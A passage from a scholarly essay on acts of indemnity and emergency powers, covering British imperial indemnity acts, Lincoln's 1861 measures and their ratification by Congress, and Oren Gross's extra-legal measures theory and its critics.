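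Natal abandoned the practice in 1906. Its new act, passed after another rebellion, deemed everything military and civil officials had done to be in good faith, but required private people to show that they had followed officials' instructions or had acted in good faith themselves. The stricter test should have applied to officials, since they had more power to abuse. *Responsible government in the Dominions* reports severe criticism of the act in both England and South Africa.

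*Responsible government in the Dominions* explains that London still allowed the act partly because it wanted martial law in Natal to end, and the colony's ministers would not end it until the act protected them from lawsuits. The ministers were in effect using the public's liberty to bargain for their own protection. Keith found no serious misuse of power under Natal's martial law, so the episode is less shocking than Jamaica, but the ministers' tactic would have worked just as well if power had been seriously misused.

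India took a stricter approach in 1919, at least on paper. During disorder in the Punjab that spring, troops under General Reginald Dyer fired on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar on 13 April and killed at least 379 people. In September the Indian legislature protected officers, and people acting under their orders, for what they had done to maintain or restore order between 30 March and 26 August. Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State for India, told the Commons that the officer must have acted in good faith and "in a reasonable belief" that his acts were necessary (Hansard).

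The requirement of a reasonable belief matters because an officer could sincerely think that he had to shoot a peaceful crowd. He would pass a test of good faith alone, but a court could still find his belief unreasonable. The act's timing was worse than its wording, because the legislature passed it before the official inquiry into the disorders had heard any evidence. Its members therefore granted protection without knowing in detail what they were forgiving.

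### The Indemnity Act 1920, clause by clause

The British act of August 1920 covered a wide range of government actions during the First World War, not just the response to a riot or rebellion. The government had requisitioned ships and goods, controlled prices, restricted imports and administered conquered territory, often on doubtful legal authority. According to Hansard, the Solicitor-General, Sir Ernest Pollock, explained the bill to the Commons in May. Hansard's *HL Deb 04 August 1920 vol 41 cc744-75* (1920) records the Lord Chancellor, Lord Birkenhead, explaining a revised version to the Lords.

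Clause 1 barred civil and criminal proceedings over acts done during the war and before the bill became law, a period of about six years. It protected anyone who held office under the Crown or worked for it in any capacity, military or civil, and anyone acting under such a person's authority. The act had to be part of the person's duty, or purport to be, or serve the defence of the realm, public safety, discipline or the public interest in some other way. The public interest category excluded very little. The important restriction was that the person must also have acted in good faith.

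The act made good faith easy to establish. A government department's certificate that someone had acted with official authority or in the course of duty was "sufficient evidence" that he had. Courts then had to presume that he had acted in good faith "unless the contrary is proved". The claimant could still sue and try to prove malice, though he would often have needed evidence that only the government held. Other governments copied the formula, and the Government of Hong Kong's *Indemnity Ordinance, 1922* (1922) uses nearly identical words. It is a reasonable compromise, since it spares honest officials from having to prove their honesty years later but does not protect dishonest ones whose bad faith can be proved.

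The bill still allowed several kinds of claim. The Crown could bring proceedings at any time, so the government kept the power to act against its own officials. People could sue for breach of contract within a year of the end of the war or of the date the claim arose, whichever was later. They could also sue over negligence in Britain, where Pollock had in mind the many accidents caused by military drivers. Disputes about patents could continue. France, Belgium and Italy had agreed to let their own courts hear claims for damage in those countries, and a claimant needed the Attorney-General's permission to sue over damage in other foreign countries.

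People who had already won a final judgment could also enforce it. This was an improvement on 1780, when Parliament cancelled judgments too. Birkenhead said the government would not deprive successful litigants "of the fruits of their victory".

Other clauses ratified what the government had done. One validated wartime restrictions on imports after a judge had held that the government had no power to impose them. Another validated the decisions of military courts in occupied territory. In German New Guinea, for example, the law had required proceedings in German, and the occupying forces had ignored it. The bill did not, however, validate defective courts-martial. An officer who had sat on one without the proper rank was safe from a lawsuit, but the convicted man could still challenge the verdict. This distinction is sensible because protecting the officer doesn't require keeping an unlawful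 sentence in force.

Clause 2, on compensation, shows that the government was protecting the Treasury as much as its officials. Owners of requisitioned ships could claim, as could people who had suffered direct loss from interference with their property or business in the United Kingdom, unless they had been enemy subjects. But they would not normally receive the market price. For goods, the bill kept the rate set by a regulation of February 1917, which was cost plus the usual pre-war profit. Birkenhead gave the example of 239 puncheons of rum that the Admiralty had taken from a Newcastle brewer for £10,000. The courts had held that the brewer was entitled to the much higher market value.

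Birkenhead told the Lords that without the bill such claims would cost about £985 million more. He thought, with some reason, that the owners were asking for profits that existed only because the war had driven prices up. But Parliament was reducing what the state had to pay for things it had already taken, which is very different from saving a well-meaning officer from ruin. The clause also gave no comparable right to people whom officials had wrongly detained, although losing one's liberty is usually worse than losing profit on goods.

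When some members objected that the bill would prevent the trial of those responsible for Amritsar, Pollock replied that India had already passed its own indemnity, though he admitted that he did not know its terms.

### The deportations to Ireland

In March 1923 the Home Secretary, William Bridgeman, had police arrest about a hundred people in Britain and send them to the Irish Free State, which interned them. He relied on regulation 14B, which predated the creation of the Free State on 6 December 1922. In May the Court of Appeal held that he no longer had the power to use it this way.

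The Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 imposed severe penalties for sending prisoners overseas, out of reach of the English courts. It also barred the King from pardoning the offender, so only Parliament could help Bridgeman.

The government's first draft of the bill was much too wide. The Spectator (1923) reports that Lord Robert Cecil, who was in charge of the bill with the Attorney-General, conceded that "verbally" it did more than indemnify the Home Secretary. It might have protected anyone who had acted illegally under 84 different regulations. Cecil narrowed it to regulation 14B, but Hansard's *House of Commons* (1923) reports that a member pointed out at the next stage that it was still too wide. The previous government had used the same regulation against Irish republicans, so the bill could have excused some of what the Black and Tans, its notorious police recruits, had done in Ireland. Cecil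 agreed to exclude orders issued before 6 December 1922. The government also limited the bill to acts done before it became law.

On 1 June the members argued hardest over good faith, which the bill did not mention. Frank Gray, a Liberal, proposed to protect only people who had "acted in good faith", as in 1920. The Attorney-General, Sir Douglas Hogg, replied that the earlier act had covered six years of unknown events, whereas this one covered a single episode for which the Home Secretary had taken responsibility. He said that a court could quickly dismiss a suit over an act done on the Home Secretary's orders, but an allegation of bad faith would need a trial. He argued that political groups could fund such suits in the names of penniless deportees, and that officials would face the threat for up to three years. He added that the deportees would receive the same compensation whether or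 not anyone had acted in bad faith.

Sir John Simon offered to let the law presume good faith if the bill allowed a claimant to prove the opposite. Hilton Young worried more about the precedent, saying that officials considering a risky course look at past indemnities before they act, and that an act without a good-faith clause would lead them to expect another. (Ministers had already gone further by promising the Bank of England indemnity bills in advance, in letters about the Bank Charter Act.) The House rejected the amendment by 194 votes to 122.

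Simon's argument was stronger. Hogg was right that the deportees did not need to prove bad faith to get their money, but his critics wanted the clause so that an official who had acted maliciously would remain liable. Hogg reasonably feared endless lawsuits, but Simon's presumption would have addressed most of that concern, since courts could have dismissed unsupported allegations.

The UK Parliament's *Restoration of Order in Ireland (Indemnity) Act 1923* (1923), which became law on 7 June, was fairer to victims than its predecessors. Each interned deportee could claim compensation within three months. A tribunal of three, including at least one present or former senior judge, would assess it as a court would assess damages for trespass. The deportees lost the £500 minimum and the treble costs that the Habeas Corpus Act guaranteed. But the government accepted an amendment for the families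 of deportees who died before their claims were settled, although under the common law those claims would have ended at death.

### What kept judgment alive?

The acts differ most in what they left for a court to decide about the official's motives.

| Act | Condition for protection | Could a court still decide whether the official met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Riots, 1780 | Acted to suppress the riots | Yes, but a losing claimant paid double costs |
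| Jamaica, 1865 | Good faith, or the governor's authority | No, once the governor certified it |
| Natal, 1906 | Good faith | Not for officials |
| India, 1919 | Good faith and a reasonable belief in necessity | Yes |
| United Kingdom, 1920 | Good faith and a public purpose | Yes, if the claimant could disprove good faith |
| United Kingdom, 1923 | Carried out an order under regulation 14B | Only whether the act was done to carry out the order |

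A good-faith clause gives claimants little protection if the official's own side decides whether he satisfied it. In 1920 an official certificate was "sufficient" evidence of authority or duty, so a claimant could rebut it with better evidence. The Irish Statute Book shows that in February 1923 the Irish Free State passed an indemnity for British forces that made a British minister's certificate on those points "conclusive", so a claimant could not rebut it even if it was false.

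In 1923 the Court of Appeal had already ruled that the deportations were illegal, and the government accepted the ruling and paid for the harm. The public therefore knew who had broken the law and how, though not whether anyone had acted from malice. The act of 1780 left open the question of malice, but the public learned almost nothing from it about the breaches. Of the two, the 1923 approach seems better, because later officials can learn from a precise finding of illegality what they may not do. Parliament could also have left the question of malice open in 1923 by adding Simon's presumption.

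The Indian act and the act of 1920 left the government free to proceed against its own officials, which is a much weaker safeguard. A government that has approved of an official's conduct, or would find a trial embarrassing, has little reason to bring a case. The government removed Dyer from his command in 1920 after the inquiry condemned the shooting, but it never prosecuted him.

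## What did Lincoln ask Congress to ratify, and what did he get?

Confederate troops took Fort Sumter, in Charleston harbour, in April 1861, little more than a month after Abraham Lincoln became President. Congress was not in session, and on 15 April Lincoln summoned it to meet on 4 July. In the eleven weeks before it met, he raised troops, blockaded the South, spent public money and let his generals detain people without trial. He had clear legal authority for some of this and none for the rest.

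### Which measures had legal support?

| Date in 1861 | Measure | Authority at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Called out 75,000 militia | Statute of 1795 |
| 19 and 27 April | Blockaded the ports of nine states | Arguable |
| Late April | Advanced $2 million to private agents | None |
| 27 April, 10 May and 2 July | Let commanders suspend habeas corpus | No statute; the Constitution was unclear |
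| 3 May | Called for 42,034 volunteers | Arguable |
| 3 May | Added 22,714 men to the regular army and 18,000 to the navy | None |

The 1795 statute let the President call out the militia to suppress insurrections and enforce the laws, and an 1807 statute let him use the army and navy in the same cases. Currie (2006), in *The Civil War Congress*, thinks Lincoln acted lawfully up to and including the blockade. That is plausible, though neither statute mentioned blockades. Lincoln's opponents argued that a blockade was an act of war and a regulation of commerce, and the Constitution leaves both to Congress.

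The volunteers were to serve for three years. Politicians had long disputed whether volunteers counted as militia, and a congressional committee soon decided that they did. Nobody could count the regular army and navy as militia, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and provide a navy.

The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus when rebellion or invasion makes it necessary for public safety, but it doesn't say who may order the suspension. After troops met resistance on their way to Washington, Lincoln authorized his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus along the route between Philadelphia and the capital. He then extended the authorization to some islands off Florida and north to New York.

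The money went to three private citizens, John A. Dix, George Opdyke and Richard Blatchford, who were to spend it on military needs. Lincoln required no security from them, as he later told Congress. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

### What did Lincoln tell Congress?

In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln said he believed the militia call and the blockade were "strictly legal". He was less sure about calling for volunteers and enlarging the army and navy. He had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public seemed to demand them and he thought them necessary, "trusting then, as now, that Congress would readily ratify them".

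Lincoln added that he believed he had done nothing beyond the "constitutional competency of Congress". This matters because a principal can ratify an agent's unauthorised act only if the principal could have authorised it beforehand. Congress could certainly have raised these troops itself.

Lincoln did not quite admit a breach, since his phrase "whether strictly legal or not" leaves open whether he had broken the law. Jefferson would have wanted a plainer admission. Still, Lincoln publicly told Congress what he had done and pointed out the doubtful measures himself, which is more than Jefferson did over the Louisiana Purchase.

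Lincoln treated habeas corpus differently. He did not ask Congress to ratify its suspension, and left it to Congress whether to legislate. He asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government fall to pieces, to avoid violating that one. The question is often quoted as his defence of breaking the law, but he went on to deny that he had faced that choice: "It was not believed that any law was violated." He argued that the framers had written the Suspension Clause for emergencies, and could not have meant the danger to run its course until Congress met, particularly when rebels might stop it from meeting.

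This is a good argument for the order of 27 April. It is weaker for the order of 2 July, which Lincoln gave two days before Congress was due to meet. It does not support his order of 14 October, which extended the suspension as far as Bangor, Maine, because by then Congress had met for a month and adjourned without giving him the power.

Lincoln did not tell Congress about the $2 million until May 1862, after the House had censured Simon Cameron, his former Secretary of War, for letting another private citizen control large sums of public money. Lincoln replied that he and the whole cabinet shared the responsibility. He said that in April 1861 the government had employed so many disloyal people that he could not trust its ordinary channels. He also conceded that some of his measures had been "without any authority of law".

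This was Lincoln's plainest admission of illegality, and it seems to have pleased his supporters. A newspaper of 28 May 1862 in the Pennsylvania Newspaper Archive quoted it and declared the matter closed for Cameron. But Lincoln made the admission thirteen months after the payment, when the House had already started assigning blame, and that was too late to count as really submitting himself to judgment.

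### Confession or claim of power?

Lincoln returned to the problem when he defended his decisions to free slaves and arm black soldiers in *Abraham Lincoln to Albert G. Hodges, April 4, 1864*, a letter to a Kentucky newspaper editor. He wrote that measures "otherwise unconstitutional, might become lawful" if they became indispensable to preserving the Constitution by preserving the nation. He compared this to amputating a limb to save a life, and added that it is never wise to give up a life to save a limb.

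One can read this as a confession, since Lincoln calls the measures "otherwise unconstitutional" and says that he took this position "right or wrong" and now avows it. Currie reads Lincoln's earlier statements similarly. He thinks Lincoln threw himself on the mercy of Congress in July 1861, and in 1862 told the country that some things matter more than obeying the Constitution.

The other reading is that Lincoln meant "become lawful" literally. If necessity makes a measure lawful, the President has broken no law and needs no forgiveness. Jeremy Bailey, introducing Lincoln's *Letter to Albert Hodges*, says that Lincoln, unlike Jefferson, thought the Constitution itself was different in an emergency and based his authority on the presidential oath. Bailey's reading fits the letter better, because Lincoln's amputation analogy is meant to show that the surgeon was right to amputate.

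But the letter is about emancipation, and its reasoning shouldn't be applied to everything Lincoln did in 1861. He asked Congress to ratify the troop increases, which would make little sense if he thought necessity had already made them lawful. The confession reading fits those increases and the $2 million, while the claim of power fits habeas corpus and emancipation. The reason for the difference may be practical. Lincoln needed Congress to fund the soldiers' pay whatever he thought of the law, but a general could hold a prisoner in a fort without a new appropriation.

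Lincoln applied his test of necessity with some restraint. He told Hodges that he had stopped two generals from freeing slaves and had objected when Cameron suggested arming black men, because he did not yet think these steps indispensable. But he alone judged when they became indispensable. Senator John Breckinridge of Kentucky had complained in July 1861 that a doctrine of necessity, with the President as its final judge, replaced a written constitution with "the will of one man".

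### Why did the resolution stall?

On 10 July 1861 the Senate began to consider a joint resolution to approve what Lincoln had done. The American Annual Cyclopaedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* prints the text. The resolution listed the militia call, the two blockade proclamations, the enlargement of the armed forces, and the orders on habeas corpus for the Philadelphia route and for Florida, and declared them all "legal and valid", as if Congress had authorised them in advance. It left out the $2 million, which Lincoln had not disclosed.

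Because the resolution bundled these measures, a senator who objected to one could not vote for the rest. Milton Latham of California approved of the blockade and the volunteers, and said he would have voted to impeach Lincoln if he had failed to act. But he would not endorse the larger regular army, which he thought unnecessary, or the suspension of habeas corpus in Maryland. Maryland's voters had elected loyal members to Congress, and Latham had seen no evidence that its judges were disloyal, so he thought the courts could have done their job.

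John Sherman, an Ohio Republican, had a different difficulty. He approved of everything Lincoln had done and said he would have done the same. But he believed that only Congress could enlarge the army or suspend habeas corpus, and he would not declare under oath that Lincoln had acted legally. Timothy Howe of Wisconsin answered that the resolution did not require this, because it made the acts legal from then on without saying that they had been legal at the time. Howe's distinction is sound, but the resolution expressed it poorly, since it "declared" the measures to be legal.

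Other Republicans saw no need to hurry. Lyman Trumbull of Illinois wanted to finish a bill defining the President's powers before excusing what he had already done. Lot Morrill of Maine thought that the measures were already constitutional and that the resolution had only encouraged people to doubt that they were. On 2 August the Senate voted 28 to 11 to take the resolution up again and 23 to 17 against sending it to a committee, but it never voted on the resolution itself.

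### What did the act of 6 August ratify?

On the next to last day of the session, supporters instead attached a ratifying section to a bill that raised a private's pay to thirteen dollars a month, and both houses passed it with little debate. The U.S. Congress' *Public Acts of the Thirty-Seventh Congress of the United States* gives the final text. Section 3 "approved" and "in all respects legalized and made valid" the President's acts, proclamations and orders since 4 March 1861 "respecting the army and navy", as well as those on the militia and volunteers, as if Congress had authorised them beforehand.

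This was ratification in the strict sense. The new wording also dealt with Sherman's objection, whether or not the drafters had him in mind, because Congress could declare an act "legalized" without taking a position on whether it had been legal before.

The section's reach is much less clear. Senator William Pitt Fessenden of Maine assured doubters that it avoided "all questions with regard to the habeas corpus" and concerned only the armed forces. Senator Grimes of Iowa told a correspondent that it confirmed everything that needed ratifying or could be ratified. The wording allows both readings, because the navy enforced the blockade and Lincoln had addressed his habeas corpus orders to army commanders.

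A note in the margin of the published statute supports Grimes. It cites proclamations 3 to 7, and the U.S. Congress' *List of the Public Acts of Congress* shows that these include both blockade proclamations and the one suspending habeas corpus in the Florida islands. The order suspending it along the Philadelphia route was not a proclamation, so the note does not cite it. But a marginal note is not part of the law, and Fessenden's assurance is better evidence of what members thought they were voting for. Congress ratified the enlarged forces and probably the blockade, but avoided deciding on the detentions that angered people most.

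### Could later approval justify earlier seizures?

Breckinridge thought that Congress could not ratify anything Lincoln had done against the Constitution. If a bare majority could make an unconstitutional act valid, he argued, it could amend the Constitution without the amendment procedure. Currie rejects this, and he is right about the army. Congress could have ordered the army's increase itself, so it claimed no new power by approving it.

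James Bayard of Delaware raised a better objection. The navy had seized ships for running the blockade. If the blockade had been illegal at the time, Congress, by ratifying it, would be taking people's property for something that was lawful when they did it. Currie reports that nobody in Congress answered this objection.

The Supreme Court faced this question in the *Prize Cases*, about four ships the navy had captured between May and early July 1861. On 10 March 1863 it ruled for the government by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier answered mainly that Lincoln had not needed approval. Grier reasoned that Congress has to declare a war against a foreign country, but a civil war starts without a declaration and the President must respond to it as he finds it. vLex's *Civil War* also treats this distinction as the centre of the decision.

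Grier then held, in the alternative, that if Lincoln had needed the consent of Congress, the act of August 1861 had worked "to perfectly cure the defect". He said that the ban on *ex post facto* laws might matter in a criminal trial, but not in a court applying international law to captured ships.

Justice Samuel Nelson dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roger Taney and two others. He argued that only Congress could create a state of war, and that it had first done so on 13 July 1861, when it let the President declare the people of a state to be in insurrection and cut off trade with them. Nelson concluded that captures made before then were void and that no later statute could validate them, because such a statute would make lawful trade illegal retroactively.

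Nelson has the stronger argument about ratification. Unlike an ordinary indemnity, this ratification would have taken people's ships and cargoes for conduct that was innocent at the time, and the court's reliance on international law would not have lessened their loss. Although the government could argue that its public announcement of the blockade warned most owners of the risk, the announcement could not oblige anyone to obey if the President had no power to impose a blockade. Currie also finds the majority's answer on this point unsatisfying, and notes that the Court did not need it because it had already held that Lincoln acted lawfully.

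### Merryman and the detentions

The Supreme Court never decided whether Lincoln could suspend habeas corpus on his own. The closest thing to a ruling came from Chief Justice Taney, who heard John Merryman's case alone in May 1861. According to Senator Trusten Polk of Missouri, soldiers had taken Merryman from his family at night, without a warrant, and locked him up in Baltimore's Fort McHenry. Taney ordered General George Cadwalader to bring Merryman to court, and Cadwalader refused, citing Lincoln's authority.

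Taney held that only Congress could suspend the writ of habeas corpus, because the suspension clause appears in the Constitution's article on Congress and because in England only Parliament had that power. Lincoln's defenders later replied that the same section also limits the executive, for example by forbidding it to spend money without an appropriation. They added that the framers had first placed the clause in the article on the courts, and that the Committee of Style had moved it. The historian James Randall, writing in 1926, thought the weight of opinion still favoured Congress.

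*The Perils of Executive Power* recounts that Taney admonished Lincoln to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed" and that Lincoln ignored him. Lincoln turned to his Attorney General, Edward Bates. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Habeas Corpus* quotes Bates's opinion that the President had "lawful discretionary power" to arrest and hold people known to be dealing criminally with the insurgents, or suspected of it with probable cause.

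Lincoln claimed to be acting lawfully, but his administration was less confident than that suggests. When the Supreme Court of Wisconsin agreed with Taney in 1863, Bates advised against taking the case to the United States Supreme Court because he thought losing there would be a disaster. His advice was prudent, but it meant that the government avoided the court that could have settled the matter.

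### The indemnity of 1863

Officials could still be sued, and some were. In April 1862 Lincoln sent Congress a *Special Message* with correspondence about the arrest of Cameron in Philadelphia. Pierce Butler, who had been held as a suspected Confederate sympathiser, was suing Cameron for assault and false imprisonment.

Congress responded with the Habeas Corpus Act of 3 March 1863, which Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism* describes as a compromise. Democrats wanted strong remedies for people whom the government had detained unconstitutionally, while many Republicans wanted the government to be able to hold suspects indefinitely. Trumbull's version lay between these positions. The House approved the final text 99 to 45, according to Voteview's *37th Congress > House > Vote 601*.

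The act provided that during the rebellion the President "is authorized to suspend" habeas corpus whenever he thought public safety required it. Civil War Months' *Final Legislation of the 37th U.S. Congress* (2023) calls this retroactive approval, but the quoted words do not approve earlier suspensions. They fit both Taney's view that the President needed Congress to grant him the power and Lincoln's view that he already had it. Congress also required the government to give the courts lists of its political prisoners, and a judge could release those whom a grand jury had not indicted.

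Officials got much clearer protection. An order from the President, or under his authority, became a defence to any lawsuit or prosecution over a search, seizure, arrest or imprisonment. A defendant could move a case from a state court, where local jurors might be hostile, to a federal one. The Supreme Court could hear appeals. Victims had to sue within two years of the wrong, or within two years of the Act's passage if the wrong came first.

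This indemnity was generous by British standards. It had no good-faith clause, and it applied to orders given at any time during the rebellion, including orders Lincoln had not yet given. An American officer after March 1863 therefore knew before making an arrest that a presidential order would protect him, whereas Dicey's cautious official had to guess what a later indemnity would cover.

Congress widened the protection twice after the war. In May 1866 it extended the defence to orders from the Secretary of War and military commanders. In March 1867 it approved and legalised what officials had done on the President's authority in imposing martial law, holding military trials and arresting suspected rebels or their helpers. It also forbade the civil courts to review these actions. Congress thus ratified many of the detentions nearly six years after it had declined to do so.

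### What happened to those who sued?

Some claimants never got a verdict, including Merryman, whose 1863 suit against Cadwalader did not come to trial. Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer, won at least a formal victory. The army arrested him in October 1864, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring against the government. In 1866 the Supreme Court held that the army could not try a civilian in a state where the ordinary courts were open, and he went free after about eighteen months in custody.

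Milligan then sued General Alvin Hovey, who had ordered his arrest, and others involved. He did not sue until March 1868, so the two-year limit restricted his claim to his last few weeks in prison. In 1871 a federal jury found in his favour and awarded him five dollars. The time limit alone cannot explain so small an award, since even a few weeks of unlawful imprisonment are worth more than five dollars. The jurors presumably thought that the army had broken the law but that Milligan deserved very little for it.

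The Supreme Court upheld the time limit in *Mitchell v. Clark* (1884). A St. Louis landlord had sued his tenant for rent, and the tenant replied that he had already paid it to the army on General John Schofield's orders. The Court held that the landlord had sued too late. Justice Samuel Miller also wrote that Congress could ratify an act and bar lawsuits over it "so far as Congress could have conferred such authority before". He regarded such statutes as ordinary acts of indemnity, which all governments pass when they need them.

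Miller's principle is close to what Lincoln had said in 1861 about the competency of Congress, and it limits what Congress can ratify. In Milligan's case, most of the justices had said that Congress could not have authorised a military trial in Indiana. The act of 1867 therefore could not make his trial lawful, however broadly Congress had worded it.

### Could Congress have refused?

When Congress met, the new soldiers were already in camp and the capital was in danger. On 13 July, Congress appropriated more than $5.7 million to pay the militia and volunteers from the day they were called up, over three weeks before it ratified the call. On 22 July, the day after the Union army lost the battle of Bull Run, it authorised up to 500,000 more volunteers. Congress could hardly have then declared that the men it was paying were in the army unlawfully. Randall complained that a President who asks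 for approval at this stage presents Congress with an "accomplished fact".

Lincoln had also chosen the date Congress would meet. There were reasons for a delay, since members had to travel long distances and some states had yet to hold their elections. But the legal scholar Daniel Farber, whom Currie cites, points out that the wait gave Lincoln more time to control policy before Congress could intervene. Locke's appeal to the legislature's absence is less persuasive when the executive decides how long that absence will last.

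Loyal members who shared the loudest critics' legal objections also risked looking like their allies. Those critics came from the border states, and Congress soon expelled three of them, including Breckinridge, for going over to the Confederacy.

Congress did refuse to approve the suspension of habeas corpus in 1861, and when it legislated in 1863 it made the government account for its prisoners. The House censured Cameron in the middle of the war. Members could evidently say no when it would not weaken the army, but their refusals made little difference. Lincoln went on extending the suspension without their approval, and in September 1862 he applied it across the country to people accused of disloyal practices.

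Congress's ratification of the troop increases is poor evidence that asking for approval restrains a president. Most members agreed with what Lincoln had done, so he would probably have got their votes even if they had felt free to refuse. A majority that disagreed would have had to stop the army's pay or impeach him while Confederate troops were a day's march from Washington.

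## Is it better to break the law openly than to stretch it?

Lincoln never made clear whether he thought he had broken the law in 1861 or acted within his constitutional powers. The difference matters a great deal to Oren Gross. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gross argues that an official who has to go beyond the law in an extreme emergency should do so openly, rather than claim that a generous reading of the law allows his actions. Gross reaches this conclusion by rejecting the two usual approaches to emergencies.

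### Why not keep the ordinary law, or adapt it?

The simplest approach, which Gross calls the Business as Usual model, is to apply the ordinary law unchanged and give the government no extra powers. Justice David Davis defended it in Lambdin Milligan's case in 1866, when he wrote that the Constitution is a law for rulers and people "equally in war and in peace". Its attraction is that it gives officials no exceptions to abuse.

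Gross thinks that officials facing a grave threat will ignore such a law. He points out that the Supreme Court refused to help Clement Vallandigham during the Civil War, though his case was much like Milligan's. It helped Milligan only after the war was over and Lincoln was dead. His other example is Israel, where interrogators in the security service used illegal force on Palestinian suspects. An official commission concluded in 1987 that a state is open to a charge of hypocrisy if it proclaims the rule of law but ignores what its agents do. Gross adds that once people notice the gap between the law and what officials do, they may lose respect for the law in general.

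This evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials who break the law in a crisis leave court cases and scandals, while those who consider breaking it and decide to obey leave little record. Even if no government facing disaster has let its constitution stop it, a strict rule can still do a lot of good by stopping officials in the many less serious cases.

The other approach is accommodation, which means reading or amending the law so that emergency measures count as lawful. Judges can interpret old statutes broadly, legislatures can pass new ones, and presidents can claim that the Constitution gave them the power all along. Gross objects that the law seldom returns to what it was. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 that was still in force when he wrote, and its governments came to use emergency orders to send strikers back to work even when nothing was urgent. In the 1970s,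 U.S. senators investigating the subject found that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933 and that almost 470 emergency provisions were still in force. In Ireland, the police stretched powers meant for use against terrorists, the courts and the public got used to it, and the legislature eventually wrote the powers into the ordinary criminal law.

Justice Robert Jackson had seen the same danger in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He wrote in dissent that an unconstitutional military order would probably last no longer than the emergency, but that a judgment upholding it was worse because it created a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later government to use.

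### How the extra-legal measures model works

Gross would leave the rule as it is. In his view, an official may break it if he believes this is necessary to protect the public from calamity, provided he openly admits what he has done. The public then decides whether to punish him or approve his action. If the public does neither, he remains liable.

Gross explains the model with the ticking-bomb case. The police hold a woman they are certain has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. It could kill thousands of people, there may be no time to evacuate, and the police are sure that only torture will make her say where it is. Gross assumes that they will torture her whatever the law says. Afterwards, they could deny it, claim that it fell short of torture, or plead necessity. They could also ask a judge for a warrant beforehand. Each of these options either hides the breach or makes torture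 lawful in some cases. Gross would keep the ban absolute and have the officers admit that they broke it.

The example is too easy, since nobody in a real police station has these certainties. Gross concedes that people can challenge every assumption in the story, and he expects them to do so when they judge the officers. But by then someone has already tortured the suspect, and the public's disapproval would do little to help her if it turns out that she knew nothing.

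The model depends on a distinction Gross takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. An officer might have good reason to torture the suspect, because it would save thousands of lives, and still do her a terrible wrong. People who look only at costs and benefits tend to miss this, because they assume that someone who chose the best option has nothing to answer for. In the model, the official must answer both questions under pressure, but the public makes the final judgment. It may agree that torture saved lives and still refuse to approve.

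The public can approve an official's breach of the law in several ways. The legislature can pass an act of indemnity or help one individual, as Congress did for Captain Little. Voters can re-elect an official who admitted the breach, if it was a major issue in the campaign. Prosecutors can decline to charge him, a jury can acquit him despite the evidence, and the executive can pardon him. Gross counts re-election as a kind of ratification, although it does not by itself end the official's legal liability.

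These are very different judgments. Voters choose a president for many reasons, a prosecutor may owe his job to the government whose official he would be charging, and a pardon may come from the person who ordered the illegal act. Gross doesn't rank them, so it is unclear which one counts as the public's verdict if voters re-elect a president and prosecutors then charge him.

Gross relies on uncertainty to stop officials from breaking the law too readily. An official who breaks the law cannot know whether the public will approve. People may decide that the danger was smaller than he thought or that he violated a value too important to give up, or they may judge badly. The more important the value, the less confident of approval he should be. He will also have to explain himself in public, which should discourage him from doing things he could not defend. Even if the public at home approves,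 a foreign court could still try him for torture.

However, the risk must not be so great that the official lets the bomb go off. Gross says only that officials will still act when the stakes are high enough. Whether the uncertainty deters them is a question of fact, and Gross concedes that the American government had come to pay damages for its officials almost automatically.

### Does the official have any authority once he leaves the law?

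David Dyzenhaus, who criticised Locke's account of prerogative, also objects to Gross's theory. McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, explains that Dyzenhaus draws on the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that law constitutes the state. On this view, a minister or a soldier has authority over other people only because the law gives it to him. If he steps outside the law, he loses that authority, and Gross has to explain why anyone should obey him.

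Dyzenhaus also fears legal "black holes", areas where officials act free of legal control. An act of indemnity can create one after the event, and the Jamaican act of 1865, with its conclusive certificates, came close to doing so.

Gross can answer that his official claims no special authority. The official is liable like anyone else until the public relieves him, so the law applies to him throughout. Captain Little's case supports this answer. Gross also says that approval need not prevent victims from getting compensation. If so, the legislature creates a black hole when it bars the victim's lawsuit, but not when it lets the suit go ahead and reimburses the official.

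This reply deals better with the official's liability than with obedience. Suppose the suspect's brother is in the police station and tries to fight off the officers. If they are acting illegally, he seems to be allowed to resist, and Gross gives no reason why he should stand aside. It is just as unclear whether a junior officer should carry out an order that his superior admits is illegal.

Dyzenhaus would rather have judges hold officials to basic legal principles even in an emergency. In a passage McCardle quotes, he admits that judges' record of doing so is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous".

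### Can the public control officials?

The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet agrees that it is better to treat emergency measures as outside the constitution than to rationalise them as consistent with it. He relies mainly on politics, and much less on the courts, to control such measures. Restraint does usually come from politics, but this approach depends heavily on the public's willingness to object.

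Gross himself gives grounds for doubt. Drawing on psychological research, he says that frightened people focus on the worst outcome, neglect how unlikely it is, and undervalue damage to liberty because it seems distant and abstract. He replies that the legislature can judge later, when the pressure has eased. That is not always possible, since Congress judged Lincoln's actions during the Civil War.

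The people who suffer most may also be a minority, or have no vote at all, like most of Governor Eyre's victims. Yet under the model, the public may approve anything. Gross accepts this, citing Judge Learned Hand's view that no constitution or court can save liberty once it has died in people's hearts. Hand may be right about a whole people that stops caring about liberty, but his argument doesn't apply when a majority cares about its own liberty and not a minority's. Protecting minorities in that position is one of the main reasons for having courts that can overrule a majority.

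### Is this Carl Schmitt's theory?

Any theory of exceptional situations invites comparison with Carl Schmitt's. Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, argued in 1922 that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and that "there exists no norm that is applicable to chaos". He thought the sovereign is whoever decides when the situation is exceptional.

Gross accepts part of this. He notes that philosophers who believe in very strong individual rights often make an exception for catastrophes. Charles Fried, for example, thought it would be fanatical to refuse to kill one innocent person if that would save a nation. Gross also compares emergencies to the sudden jumps that mathematicians study in catastrophe theory, where the rules describing a system's normal behaviour no longer apply.

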